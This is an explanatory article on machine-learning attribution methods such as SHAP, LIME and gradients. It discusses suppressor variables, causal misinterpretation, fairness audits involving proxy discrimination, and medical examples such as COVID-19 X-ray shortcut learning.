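Haufe and colleagues propose the statistical association property as a minimum standard for attribution methods. A method has this property if it gives scores further from zero than chance would produce only to features that are statistically associated with the target. Such a method may still give an associated feature a score of zero.

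The table shows several methods applied to the case above, where X1 = −1 and X2 = 2, assuming that Y and X2 are normally distributed with a variance of 1.

| Method | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal SHAP | −1 | 2 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Permutation importance (rise in mean squared error) | 4 | 2 |
| Average output among cases with the same value | −0.5 | 0 |
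| Covariance between the feature and the output | 1 | 0 |

Conditional SHAP credits X2 even though it takes correlations into account. X2 is uninformative on its own, but once X1 is known, X2 shows how much distortion to remove.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for many methods on a similar problem with two classes. Together with earlier work, their results show that the property fails for:

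- gradients, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and the related deep Taylor decomposition;
- LIME and both forms of SHAP;
- counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would alter a decision;
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies;
- permutation importance and pixel flipping, a form of deletion test.

Keeping only the highest-scored features would not solve the problem, because a suppressor can get more weight than the informative feature. In the two-class problem, the suppressor's weight is c·s₁/s₂ times the informative feature's, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. If c is 0.8 and the informative feature is three times as noisy as the suppressor, the suppressor gets 2.4 times as much weight.

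A few methods, including the last two in the table, gave the suppressor a score of zero. Wilming and colleagues say this is because these methods use correlations in the training data. One version of the Shapley value, which divides up the share of the target's variance that the model explains, also gave zero when a single model supplied all the values, but gave a nonzero score when each subset of features had its own model.

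The property is too strict for some problems. Suppose the target is 1 when two fair coins land differently and 0 when they match. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, so a method with the property must give both a score of zero, even though together they determine the target. For this reason, Martin and Haufe (2026) accept in *cc-Shapley* that looking at one feature at a time is not enough.

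### The case that faithfulness is not enough

Haufe and colleagues argue that explaining only the model's function cannot serve three common purposes of attribution: diagnosing faults in models and data, making scientific discoveries, and choosing interventions.

Their central point is that one function can have different meanings in different data. Suppose that in a second dataset X1 and X2 are independent and Y is their sum. The best model is again f = X1 + X2, and marginal SHAP again gives −1 and +2 for the same inputs. But here X2 is informative about Y, and the model adds two pieces of evidence instead of removing noise. Someone who sees only the function and the scores cannot tell which dataset the model comes from. This also applies to models that people consider easy to interpret, since a linear model's weights would be 1 and 1 in both datasets.

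A doctor who knows that a disease is unrelated to age might reject a good model that uses age to correct another input, because age has a high attribution score. A high score for a hospital's watermark could look just as odd but reveal a real fault. The developer should usually keep the age correction and remove the watermark, but cannot tell the two cases apart from the scores alone.

A researcher using attributions to look for genes involved in a disease may find a suppressor instead. For instance, a gene whose activity reflects only how long a sample waited in the laboratory could help a model correct the readings for other genes.

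**Intervention.** Changing X2 in the world changes X1 by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the model's output stays the same. Editing only the value of X2 entered into the model changes the output. Neither change affects Y.

Faithfulness tests do not detect the problem, because removing a suppressor makes the model worse. With the variances used in the table, the full model has no error. If a developer removes X2 and retrains, the mean squared error rises to 0.5, half that of a model with no features. A deletion test or a retraining test would therefore rate an explanation more highly for giving X2 a high score.

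### Why a faithful method must credit a suppressor

Defenders of SHAP can reply that the model f = X1 + X2 does depend on X2. Changing X2 from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to −1, and an attribution of zero to X2 would hide this. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, likewise stresses that such tools explain the model, not the world.

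This reply is right about what the scores mean, and scores with that meaning have several uses. An engineer needs to know that an error in a patient's recorded age would change the prediction. A hospital needs to know which measurements the software requires. Haufe and colleagues themselves accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to find every feature the model uses. The statistical association property would be harmful for that purpose, since dropping X2 because of a zero score would ruin an otherwise perfect model.

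A description of the model is not enough to show that a high-scoring feature is a sign of disease, a promising gene or a good target for treatment. Those claims need evidence about how the features relate to the outcome being predicted.

### Reducing scores for suppressors

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, offer a method for people who want attributions to reflect relevance to the target. Their method, PatternLocal, works in three steps:

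1. Use LIME or a similar method to fit a linear model with weights w around the case.
2. Take real training examples near the case and calculate the linear model's output for each, ỹ = w·x.
3. Score each feature by how strongly it varies with that output, cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (var(ỹ) + λ), where λ is a constant that stabilises the estimate.

For the model f = X1 + X2, using all the data with λ = 0, the method gives X1 a score of 1 and X2 a score of 0. Gjølbye and colleagues use the linear model's output in the third step instead of the true label, because using the label would explain the task and not the model. The method is still a compromise, because X2's score of 0 does not reveal that the model's function depends on X2.

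They also worked through a nonlinear example with two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distortion d. The features are x1 = s₁ + d, x2 = s₂ − d and x3 = d, and the label depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients all gave substantial scores to the suppressor x3, while PatternLocal's average score for it was close to zero. Their proof that the score is exactly zero uses the covariances of the whole population, which can differ from those in a small neighbourhood.

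The main experiments used images of simple block shapes on noisy backgrounds. When the noise is correlated across pixels, a model can use background pixels to remove noise from the shape, so those pixels become suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods when the label depended on a combination of two shapes. It also did well when shapes could move and rotate, but with correlated noise, two edge detectors that do not use the model matched or beat it. In a further test with two shapes, the other methods got worse as the noise became more correlated, while PatternLocal stayed about the same.

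Results on brain scans with artificial lesions were less favourable. In the table, "distance" measures how far the attribution would have to move across the image to match the lesions, and "outside" is the share of the attribution that falls outside them. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Outside, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Outside, scores above 0.9 |
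|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

With all scores included, PatternLocal did worse than every method tested except LIME. With only the highest scores included, it had the best distance, but Integrated Gradients still placed a smaller share of its attribution outside the lesions on average. This share varied greatly between scans. Part of PatternLocal's error arises because it scores whole patches, which can be larger than a lesion. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods.

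The researchers also tuned the methods' settings on images for which they knew the correct regions. Someone explaining a real medical model would not know the correct regions, and might choose worse settings.

### From association to cause

A feature can be associated with the target and still get a misleading score. Martin and Haufe explain why with a blood test for diabetes. In their simulated data, a patient's glucose reading is

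85 + 0.4 × (grams of carbohydrate at breakfast) + 40 if the patient has diabetes + noise.

We would expect a reading of 125 from a healthy patient who ate 100 grams or from a diabetic patient who ate nothing. A large breakfast therefore makes diabetes a less likely explanation of the reading, so its Shapley value is negative. This is collider bias, in which two independent causes of the same effect become associated once the effect is known. Breakfast is a suppressor here, and its negative score does not mean that eating a large breakfast is good for health.

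In a second simulation, people with a high body mass index had diabetes more often, as in reality. But when the features also included glucose and long-term average blood sugar, the Shapley values made a high body mass index seem to lower the risk. The statistical association property would not rule out this result, because body mass index is associated with diabetes. The sign of the Shapley values is wrong only if a reader takes it to describe the overall relationship between body mass index and diabetes.

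Martin and Haufe remove collider bias by replacing observed values of the other features with values set by an imagined experiment. If an experimenter sets glucose to 125, the reading gives no information about why it is high, so breakfast gets a score of zero. The calculation requires a correct causal diagram. Glucose still gets a high score because high glucose is a sign of diabetes, so even these scores do not show what to treat.

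Flaxman and colleagues simulated 50 versions of each of their five causal diagrams to measure how much SHAP scores can differ from causal effects. The true effect is the change in the outcome, in units of the outcome's standard deviation, when a feature moves from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. SHAP scores are on a different scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

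| Feature's role | True effect | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of the outcome | 1.33 | 0.52 |
| Cause that acts only through another feature | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| Shares a recorded cause with the outcome | 0 | 0.07 |
| Effect of the outcome | 0 | 0.52 |
| Joint effect of the outcome and another feature | 0 | 0.53 |

SHAP gave the same score to a direct cause of the outcome and to an effect of it. It did better when a feature and the outcome shared a cause, because the model could use that cause directly and gained little from the other feature. Across eight kinds of simulated data, the correlation between SHAP scores and true effects ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. In all eight, the plain correlation between each feature and the outcome matched the true effects at least as well as SHAP did.

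Switching to another version of SHAP did not help. When the researchers added a column calculated from the outcome, three versions gave it scores of 0.37 to 0.70, although changing that column could not affect the outcome. One of the three was marginal SHAP. It is also called "interventional" SHAP, but this name does not mean that its scores predict the results of interventions in the world.

The researchers also used data from a marketing experiment in which 42,613 customers were randomly sent an email or nothing. The outcome was whether the customer visited the website, and the researchers added a noisy copy of it to the data. SHAP ranked this copy first with a score of 3.67, while the email scored 0.09, about the same as a column of random noise. The researchers' own method, FADO, uses a network trained on simulated data to estimate causal effects from a table. It also gave the copy a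 large effect, +1.03, and failed to detect the email's real effect. A method designed for causal questions can therefore make the same mistake when the table is its only source of information.

CHAI's post shows how such a mistake could happen in a hospital. A model predicts that a patient may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and an attribution method lists low blood pressure as the main reason. A clinician may infer that sepsis lowered the patient's blood pressure. That could be true, but the score means only that the low reading raised the model's estimate of the risk. The score would be the same if the pressure had fallen because of bleeding or a drug. Raising the blood pressure might be necessary and might lower the predicted risk, but it would not cure the infection.

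### When the scores match expert knowledge

The sepsis attribution is persuasive because doctors already associate low blood pressure with sepsis, but a plausible attribution need not be faithful. Haufe and colleagues cite a controlled study in which attribution methods mostly highlighted conspicuous parts of images, whether or not those parts were informative about the target. Wilming and colleagues warn that a pathologist may look for familiar patterns in a heatmap and ignore the rest, which would reinforce any mistaken beliefs the pathologist has.

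Attributions that match the facts in one case may not match them in the next. CHAI describes a brain tumour classifier that was right about two scans. ReX, an explanation tool that looks for parts of an image that are enough to produce the prediction, highlighted the tumour in one scan and the patient's eyeball in the other. CHAI concludes that the model used the eyeball instead of the tumour in the second scan. ReX's result shows only that the eyeball was enough, and the tumour might have been enough too. Even so, a model that can predict a tumour from an eyeball alone is unsafe.

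Three checks can test a match:

- Change the expected feature and rerun the model. If replacing the tumour with realistic healthy tissue leaves the prediction unchanged, the prediction does not depend on the tumour.
- Use cases that separate the expected feature from likely shortcuts. Developers of brain imaging models now often remove the eyes and skull from scans before training, and the same edit can serve as a test.
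- Ask experts to write down which features they expect before they see any scores, and compare the two lists over many cases.

### When the scores contradict expert knowledge

When an attribution highlights a feature that experts did not expect, the attribution may be wrong, the model may be faulty, or the experts may have something to learn. Each possibility needs a different check. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use a complex pattern nobody has noticed before, so an expert could reject a correct explanation.

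| Possible reason | Check |
|---|---|
| The attribution is unfaithful | Change the feature in the model's input and see whether the output responds |
| The feature is a suppressor | Compare outcomes across its values, first in all cases and then among cases with similar values of related features |
| The feature contains the outcome | Find out when and how staff recorded it |
| The model has learned a shortcut | Test the model on data from places where the shortcut should not work |
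| The pattern is real but unknown | Look for it in independent data, then run an experiment |

In the age example, the second check would show that the disease is equally common among 40-year-olds and 80-year-olds, but that among patients with a blood pressure reading of 140, it is much more common in the younger group. A suppressor typically produces this pattern, but the two coins would produce a similar one, so the analyst also needs to know how age affects blood pressure. Even a genuine suppressor can cause errors if the model is used on a population where blood pressure rises with age at a different rate.

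Biological discoveries need the most follow-up. In *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*, Nativel, Dandou and colleagues (2026) recommend treating a gene with a high SHAP score as a hypothesis, partly because SHAP can divide importance arbitrarily between correlated genes. Researchers can establish that the gene helps to predict the cancer's course by testing whether the score is stable and whether the finding holds in independent groups of patients. But to show that the gene plays a part in the disease, they need laboratory experiments that alter the gene or its activity.

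## Judging bias from attributions

Writers on SHAP often call the Shapley value a "fair" way to divide a prediction among features. "Fair" means only that the division satisfies Shapley's axioms, which place no conditions on how the model treats people. Suppose a lender's model rejects every applicant of one race. Exact Shapley values would show that the model relies on race, but it would still reject the same people.

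*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) describes three standard criteria for fairness between groups. The table applies them to an invented lender whose model approves every applicant who lives in one district and rejects all others. Groups A and B are the same size, and 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the district. In each group, half of the applicants would repay a loan, both inside and outside the district.

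| Criterion | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (demographic parity) | Share of applicants approved | 80% | 20% |
| Separation (equalised odds) | Share approved among those who would repay | 80% | 20% |
| | Share approved among those who would not | 80% | 20% |
| Sufficiency | Share who would repay among those approved | 50% | 50% |
| | Share who would repay among those rejected | 50% | 50% |

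The model satisfies sufficiency perfectly and misses the other two criteria by 60 percentage points. As Amri-Jouidel and colleagues point out, a model cannot generally satisfy all three, so choosing between them is an ethical decision, which cannot be settled by looking at attributions.

### Proxies and the score of zero

The lender's model does not use group membership, so marginal SHAP gives that feature a score of 0 for every applicant. District gets +0.5 for residents and −0.5 for everyone else, because the average output is 0.5. All these scores are correct, yet the groups' approval rates differ by 60 percentage points. District is a proxy for group membership, so this bias is called proxy discrimination. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) gives the historical example of redlining, in which some banks denied loans to certain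 racial groups based on where they lived.

Removing a protected attribute can create a proxy that was not there before. In an example from Grabowicz and colleagues, clerks set interest rates by the formula

rate = base − x1 − z,

where x1 is the applicant's relative salary and z is positive for White applicants and negative for others. The clerks ignore the zip code, x2, but it has a correlation of r with race. If a developer trains a linear model on these rates without race, the model becomes

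rate = base − x1 − r·x2.

Suppose the two racial groups are the same size, z is 1 or −1, and x2 has a standard deviation of 1. The clerks' average rates then differ by 2 between the groups, and the new model's differ by 2r², or 0.72 for r = 0.6. Marginal SHAP would correctly attribute none of this remaining gap to race. Grabowicz and colleagues recommend removing the influence of race while keeping every other feature's influence at its original level, which here leaves base − x1.

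*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists surnames and occupations as other possible proxies. It also distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex ones, which are sets of features jointly linked to the protected attribute. A complex proxy is harder to find in a list of scores because each of its features may have a low score and look harmless.

A similar pattern appears in real data. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) trained a neural network on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. Race had an average absolute SHAP value of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education. But the network predicted a high income for one racial group 0.564 times as often as for the other. They suggest that race influenced the predictions through correlated features, but they did not test whether those features acted as stand-ins for race or predicted income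 for other reasons.

Conditional SHAP does give group membership some credit in the lending example, +0.15 for members of group A and −0.15 for members of group B. But it too can miss a dependence between the protected attribute and the model's output. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) describes a case equivalent to the model f = x1, where x1 is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability and the protected attribute is x1². The average output is 0 both for people with x1² = 1 and for people with x1² = 4, so marginal and conditional SHAP both give the protected attribute zero credit. Yet if a lender approved everyone with an output above 1.5, it would approve half of the people with x1² = 4 and none of those with x1² = 1.

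Retraining makes the search for proxies less reliable. Caraker and colleagues apply their impossibility theorem to an auditor who flags a proxy if it ranks above a correlated, legitimate feature. When the two features are interchangeable, this auditor flags the proxy in about half of all retrained models. A zip code might rank third in one model and eighth in the next. They propose averaging over many models, which suits an audit of a training procedure but not an investigation of one lender's past decisions.

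### Dividing a group gap among features

Completeness is useful for studying a gap between groups. Because everyone shares the same baseline output,

average output for A − average output for B = Σ (average φᵢ in A − average φᵢ in B),

where the sum runs over the features. In the lending example, the average score for district is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 in group A and −0.3 in group B. The difference is 0.6, so district accounts for the entire gap.

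*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a page in the SHAP documentation, applies this method to 10,000 simulated borrowers. Men and women default equally often in the simulation, but some records contain errors. The gaps below are in predicted risk of default.

| Error in the records | Overall gap | Features with a gap in SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Women's incomes are too low | Women higher | Income |
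| Some of women's defaults are missing | None | None |
| Some of women's defaults are missing, and the model has a shopping score correlated with sex | Women lower | Shopping score |
| The same, and women's job histories are too short | None measurable | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |

In the first row, the method correctly identifies the feature with the error. But the SHAP documentation warns that the result would look the same if the records were correct and women really did earn less, and a lender would need to respond differently in that case.

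The second row shows an error that cannot be detected from the scores. The simulation records defaults for 40% of men and 30% of women, but no feature reveals a borrower's sex, so the model predicts about 35% for both. An auditor who compared these predictions with the records would conclude that the model overestimates women's risk, although it underestimates everyone's.

A model trained to predict the wrong thing can do serious harm. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes a 2019 study of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm treated past use of health care as a measure of need. Black patients had used less care, largely because they faced barriers to getting it, so they were less likely to be selected even when they were sicker. An attribution could describe this algorithm's calculations perfectly without showing that it was predicting the wrong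 thing.

The documentation suggests adding sex to the model as a diagnostic. When the simulation did this for the last row of the table, the gap in the shopping score moved to sex, while the gap in job history stayed. This implies that the shopping score gap came from missing defaults and the job history gap from faulty job histories. The inference depends on knowing that men and women default equally often. If they did not, the real difference would move to sex as well.

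Dividing the gap among features can also help a developer anticipate the effects of a remedy. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues imagine that income raises the approval rate for both sexes, but more for men. Reducing income's role would then narrow the gap by lowering approvals for everyone. If marital status instead raised approvals for men and lowered them for women, reducing its role would help women at men's expense. In their analysis of census data, under most of the five attribution rules they tried, age and working hours disadvantaged women and marital status disadvantaged men.

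### Whether a feature's use is justified

None of this shows whether the lender may use the district. A 60-point gap might be acceptable if the loans were emergency aid and the district had just flooded, but using the district would be redlining if the lender had chosen it to exclude group B. The model, the SHAP scores and the division of the gap would be the same in both cases.

Grabowicz and colleagues note that US law allows some decisions with unequal effects when there is a "business necessity". They cite graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they had applied to departments that admitted fewer people. The admissions process was judged legal, but someone who saw only a large attribution score for "department" would not know this. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025)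 also requires background knowledge to identify unjustified proxies. Its method needs a definition of aptitude for the task and a way to match people of equal aptitude across groups.

The opposite mistake is to treat any nonzero score for a protected attribute as proof of discrimination. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied predictions of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. A family history of the disease is a known risk factor, but Black participants were more likely to say they did not know theirs. A recorded family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for White participants and had no detectable effect for Black participants. Having no recorded history was therefore less reassuring for a Black patient.

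A model without access to race cannot make this distinction. Zink and colleagues compared such a model with one that included race and let the effect of family history differ by race. In the second model, a Black patient without a recorded family history had 38% higher odds of cancer than a similar White patient. If both had a recorded history, the Black patient's odds were about 22% lower. SHAP would give race a nonzero score in this model, partly because race corrects for an unreliable feature, much as a suppressor variable does.

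Removing race from the model would have put Black patients at a disadvantage. They made up 69.1% of the sample. Their share of the half with the highest predicted risk was 74.4% when the model used race and 66.1% when it did not. The model without race also underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. Including race barely improved the ranking of patients, with AUC for Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other factors, such as access to care, probably contribute to the effect of race. They also warn that adjusting for race can perpetuate disparities in other settings, for instance when the model learns from a biased target. A hospital cannot tell from the score for race whether including it reduces or perpetuates disparities, so it has to check predictions against outcomes in each group.

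### Opposite contributions that cancel

Equal average outputs can hide large differences in how features contribute. In the simulation with two errors, the shopping score lowered women's predicted risk and job history raised it. The averages matched, but a woman who did not shop at that brand was penalised for her faulty job history without the offsetting benefit.

Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, measure this effect in medical image classifiers. In their November 2026 paper, a network converts each image into a list of internal features, and a final linear layer adds them up with weights. Each feature's contribution is its value times its weight. For patients with the same true diagnosis, the researchers compare a group's average contributions with the average for all patients. They then calculate

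cancellation ratio = 1 − |gap in output| / Σ |gap in each contribution|.

If one feature raises a group's average output by 0.30 and another lowers it by 0.25, the output gap is only 0.05, but the sizes of the two features' gaps add up to 0.55. The cancellation ratio is 0.91, so 91% of the difference in contributions does not show up in the output.

The researchers trained 960 models to detect malignant skin lesions or glaucoma and compared each method at its fairest settings. Models trained only to equalise outputs between groups had cancellation ratios of 0.63 to 0.83. Adding a penalty for gaps in contributions lowered these ratios to between 0.29 and 0.46 and reduced the remaining differences in error rates by 9.0% to 38.7%. Balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

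These figures may overstate the improvement in error rates. The researchers picked the fairest settings using test data, and the combined methods had 25 settings each while the original methods had five, so the combined methods were more likely to produce a good result by chance. The cancellation ratio also depends on how the network divides its calculation into features. Merging the two features in the example above would leave a single gap of 0.05 and a ratio of zero, without changing any prediction. The exact formula applies only when the final layer is linear.

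Mougan and colleagues propose a standard called equal treatment, which is stricter than equal outputs. It requires the whole distribution of SHAP scores to be the same in each group. They test for it by training a second classifier to predict people's group from their scores. In the lending example, the district score alone would give such a classifier an AUC of 0.80. Ferrara (2026) says in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that if the classifier does better than chance, this proves that the model treats the groups differently.

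That conclusion is too strong if "treats differently" means that the model applies different rules. Suppose a lender uses the same formula for everyone, adding income and savings, and one group has higher incomes while the other has equally higher savings. The groups' totals match, but the attribution scores still reveal which group a person belongs to. The test detects that the groups differ in features the model uses, and someone must still decide whether that difference is unfair.

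### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Explanations can be less faithful to a model for some groups than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), using LIME, SHAP and two kinds of simple model that imitate a complex one across all cases. They measured fidelity, or how closely the predictions implied by an explanation match the original model's. The table shows how far fidelity for the worst-affected group fell below the average, in percentage points of accuracy. The first results column is for explanations of a logistic regression, and the other three are for explanations of a neural network.

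| Prediction | Groups | LIME (logistic regression) | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 2.0 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Gaps were small in most settings but large for the bar exam. That dataset has five racial groups and only about 2,000 test cases, so the worst result may come from a small group and be less precise than the others. For income, LIME's fidelity to the neural network differed by 20.6 points between men and women. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

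SHAP had no gap between the two groups when it used every feature. This follows from completeness and does not show that SHAP is equally informative about both groups in other ways. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the number of features in the explanation, as practitioners often do to make charts readable.

These gaps matter for bias audits because a simplified model can misrepresent how unequal the original is. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two models' group gaps equals the difference between the groups' average imitation errors. For example, if a model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, but its imitation approves 60% and 50%, an audit of the imitation alone would find a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20.

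Retraining LIME with more weight on the cases it got wrong reduced the gaps for the neural network on three of the four datasets, but some gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Making the original model fairer also reduced some gaps. For the decision tree on the bar exam data, the average gap in fidelity between groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8 when measured by accuracy, but a gap of 7.0 points remained when measured by AUC.

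### Do biased models have biased explanations?

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2020) is more optimistic about using attributions to detect discrimination. It treats demographic parity as equivalent to a negligible SHAP value for the protected attribute. The test case is COMPAS, a commercial system that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Jain and colleagues had no access to the system, so they trained boosted trees to imitate its ratings. Race had an average absolute SHAP value of 0.05, compared with 0.01 after they shuffled race among the defendants. Being White increased the chance of a low-risk rating.

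This shows that the imitation used race but not that COMPAS did, because the imitation could have used race to reproduce differences that COMPAS derived from features missing from the data. Mougan and colleagues prove that the equivalence Jain and colleagues assume is correct for a linear model with independent features. Proxies exist only when features are correlated, so the equivalence fails in the cases that most concern an auditor.

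A weaker version of the slogan is true. Mougan and colleagues also prove that if a model's outputs depend on group membership, the distribution of its SHAP scores must differ between groups. In the lending example, the bias appears in the scores for district, so an auditor can find it by comparing every feature's scores across groups, but not by looking only at the score for the protected attribute.

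Explanations have also helped people notice problems. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes research on models that predict reoffending among young people. LIME indicated that the models relied largely on static variables, and the paper calls these explanations essential for revealing the bias. It concludes that explainability "strongly supports" fairness.

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2023), Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues examined such claims in 175 articles and found many vague or poorly matched to what the methods can do. They criticise Jain and colleagues for overlooking proxies. They add that demographic parity does not require a low attribution score for the protected attribute. If two groups differ in their average credit scores, a lender may have to take group membership into account to approve them at equal rates.

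In their survey, Deck and colleagues also report a dispute about whether auditors need explanations at all. If a regulator cares only about who gets approved, approval rates show this directly. Explanations are more useful when the regulator wants to know what produced the rates. Deck and colleagues ask anyone who claims a fairness benefit to state which explanation method they mean, which kind of fairness it improves, how it does so and who benefits.

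A dishonest model owner can also make a biased model's attributions look unbiased. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) concludes that explanations produced after training cannot certify that a model is fair, and that fair explanations are not the same as a fair model.

### An order for an audit

An auditor should begin with results for whole groups. A credit-denial notice that named the district would be accurate for every rejected applicant, but no single notice would reveal the 60-point gap.

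1. **Measure outcomes and error rates by group.** Choose the fairness criterion before looking at the results, and check how staff recorded the outcomes that define an error. Give each gap a margin of uncertainty. If a lender approves 15 of 20 people in one group and 12 of 20 in another, the gap is 15 points, but a rough 95% interval runs from −14 to 44. With 2,000 people in each group, it runs from 12 to 18. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that adapt to the size of each group, because a fixed limit raises false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones.
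2. **Use attributions to locate possible causes.** Divide the gap among all the features, including those that reduce it, and look for large contributions that cancel. Explain the same output that showed the gap. The simulated borrowers' SHAP scores, for example, divided a gap in log-odds, which can differ from the gap in approvals once the lender applies a cut-off. Even if the outputs match on average, this step can reveal errors that offset each other.
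3. **Change the suspected features to confirm the causes.** In the lending example, switching every applicant's recorded group would change no decisions. Shuffling districts among all applicants would bring both approval rates to about 50%, which confirms that the model's use of district produces the gap. The developer should then retrain without district and repeat the first step, because another proxy may take its place.

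The third step needs a measure that responds only to changes in the protected attributes. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari vary these attributes, average the predicted probabilities and report the entropy of that average, which measures uncertainty. A model that gave everyone a 50% chance regardless of race would therefore get the worst possible result, 1 bit. Their finding that 96% of the census cases were discriminatory may partly reflect uncertain predictions. Comparing each person's prediction before and after the change avoids this problem.

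## Using attributions in medicine

Developers and reviewers of medical AI use attributions to look for flaws in a model, and can follow up anything odd with further tests. Clinicians use them to decide whether to act on one prediction about one patient, often within minutes and with no way to rerun the model. A heatmap can therefore be good enough to prompt further tests without helping a clinician decide whether to act on the prediction.

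### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

The training data was suspect because the earlier teams had taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues did the same, with 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital. Anything that consistently differs between two such sources, such as the style of the lettering, separates infected from uninfected patients perfectly. A network can therefore score well by recognising the source, without learning anything about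 the disease.

The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their performance, measured by AUC, on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A near-perfect network that lost half of its advantage over guessing would fall to an AUC of about 0.75. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish data, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. These networks also did badly on outside data.

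DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same problem, so the networks' complexity did not cause it. The two sources also defined a positive case differently. X-rays published in papers probably show clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish patients had positive laboratory tests and might have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

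These tests gave good evidence, without needing attributions, that the networks relied on something specific to their sources, but they did not identify what it was.

### Confirming what the heatmaps suggested

To find candidate shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baseline images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use these regions to look for COVID-19, but lettering and patients' positions differed between the image sources.

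The heatmaps alone were weak evidence, because heatmaps can highlight markings that a model ignores, as they did with the planted hospital tags. So the researchers edited the X-rays and reran the networks. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images. For comparison, they made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size.

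| Edit | Change in log-odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image given the positive image's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative image with the shoulders moved up | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

An increase of 13.85 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about a million. These figures come from individual images, so the typical effect could be much smaller. But the edits barely changed the signs of disease in the lungs, and the output changed in the direction the researchers had predicted.

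They also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed how opaque the lungs appeared, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the borders of the image. Together, these changes reliably reversed the original networks' diagnoses. Because many features changed at once, this test could not show which of them mattered. Editing the markers and shoulders separately gave better evidence of that, and the researchers got the idea for those edits from the heatmaps.

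Testing on data from other hospitals can fail to reveal some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in images from new hospitals, networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body. If men were more often infected in both the original and new hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and keep its accuracy. The researchers reasonably infer that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease, but they did not measure that share directly.

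According to the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, Janizek warned that a model may seem to behave well on a few X-rays but have problems that become apparent only across many. DeGrave thought these models were rarely, if ever, used clinically.

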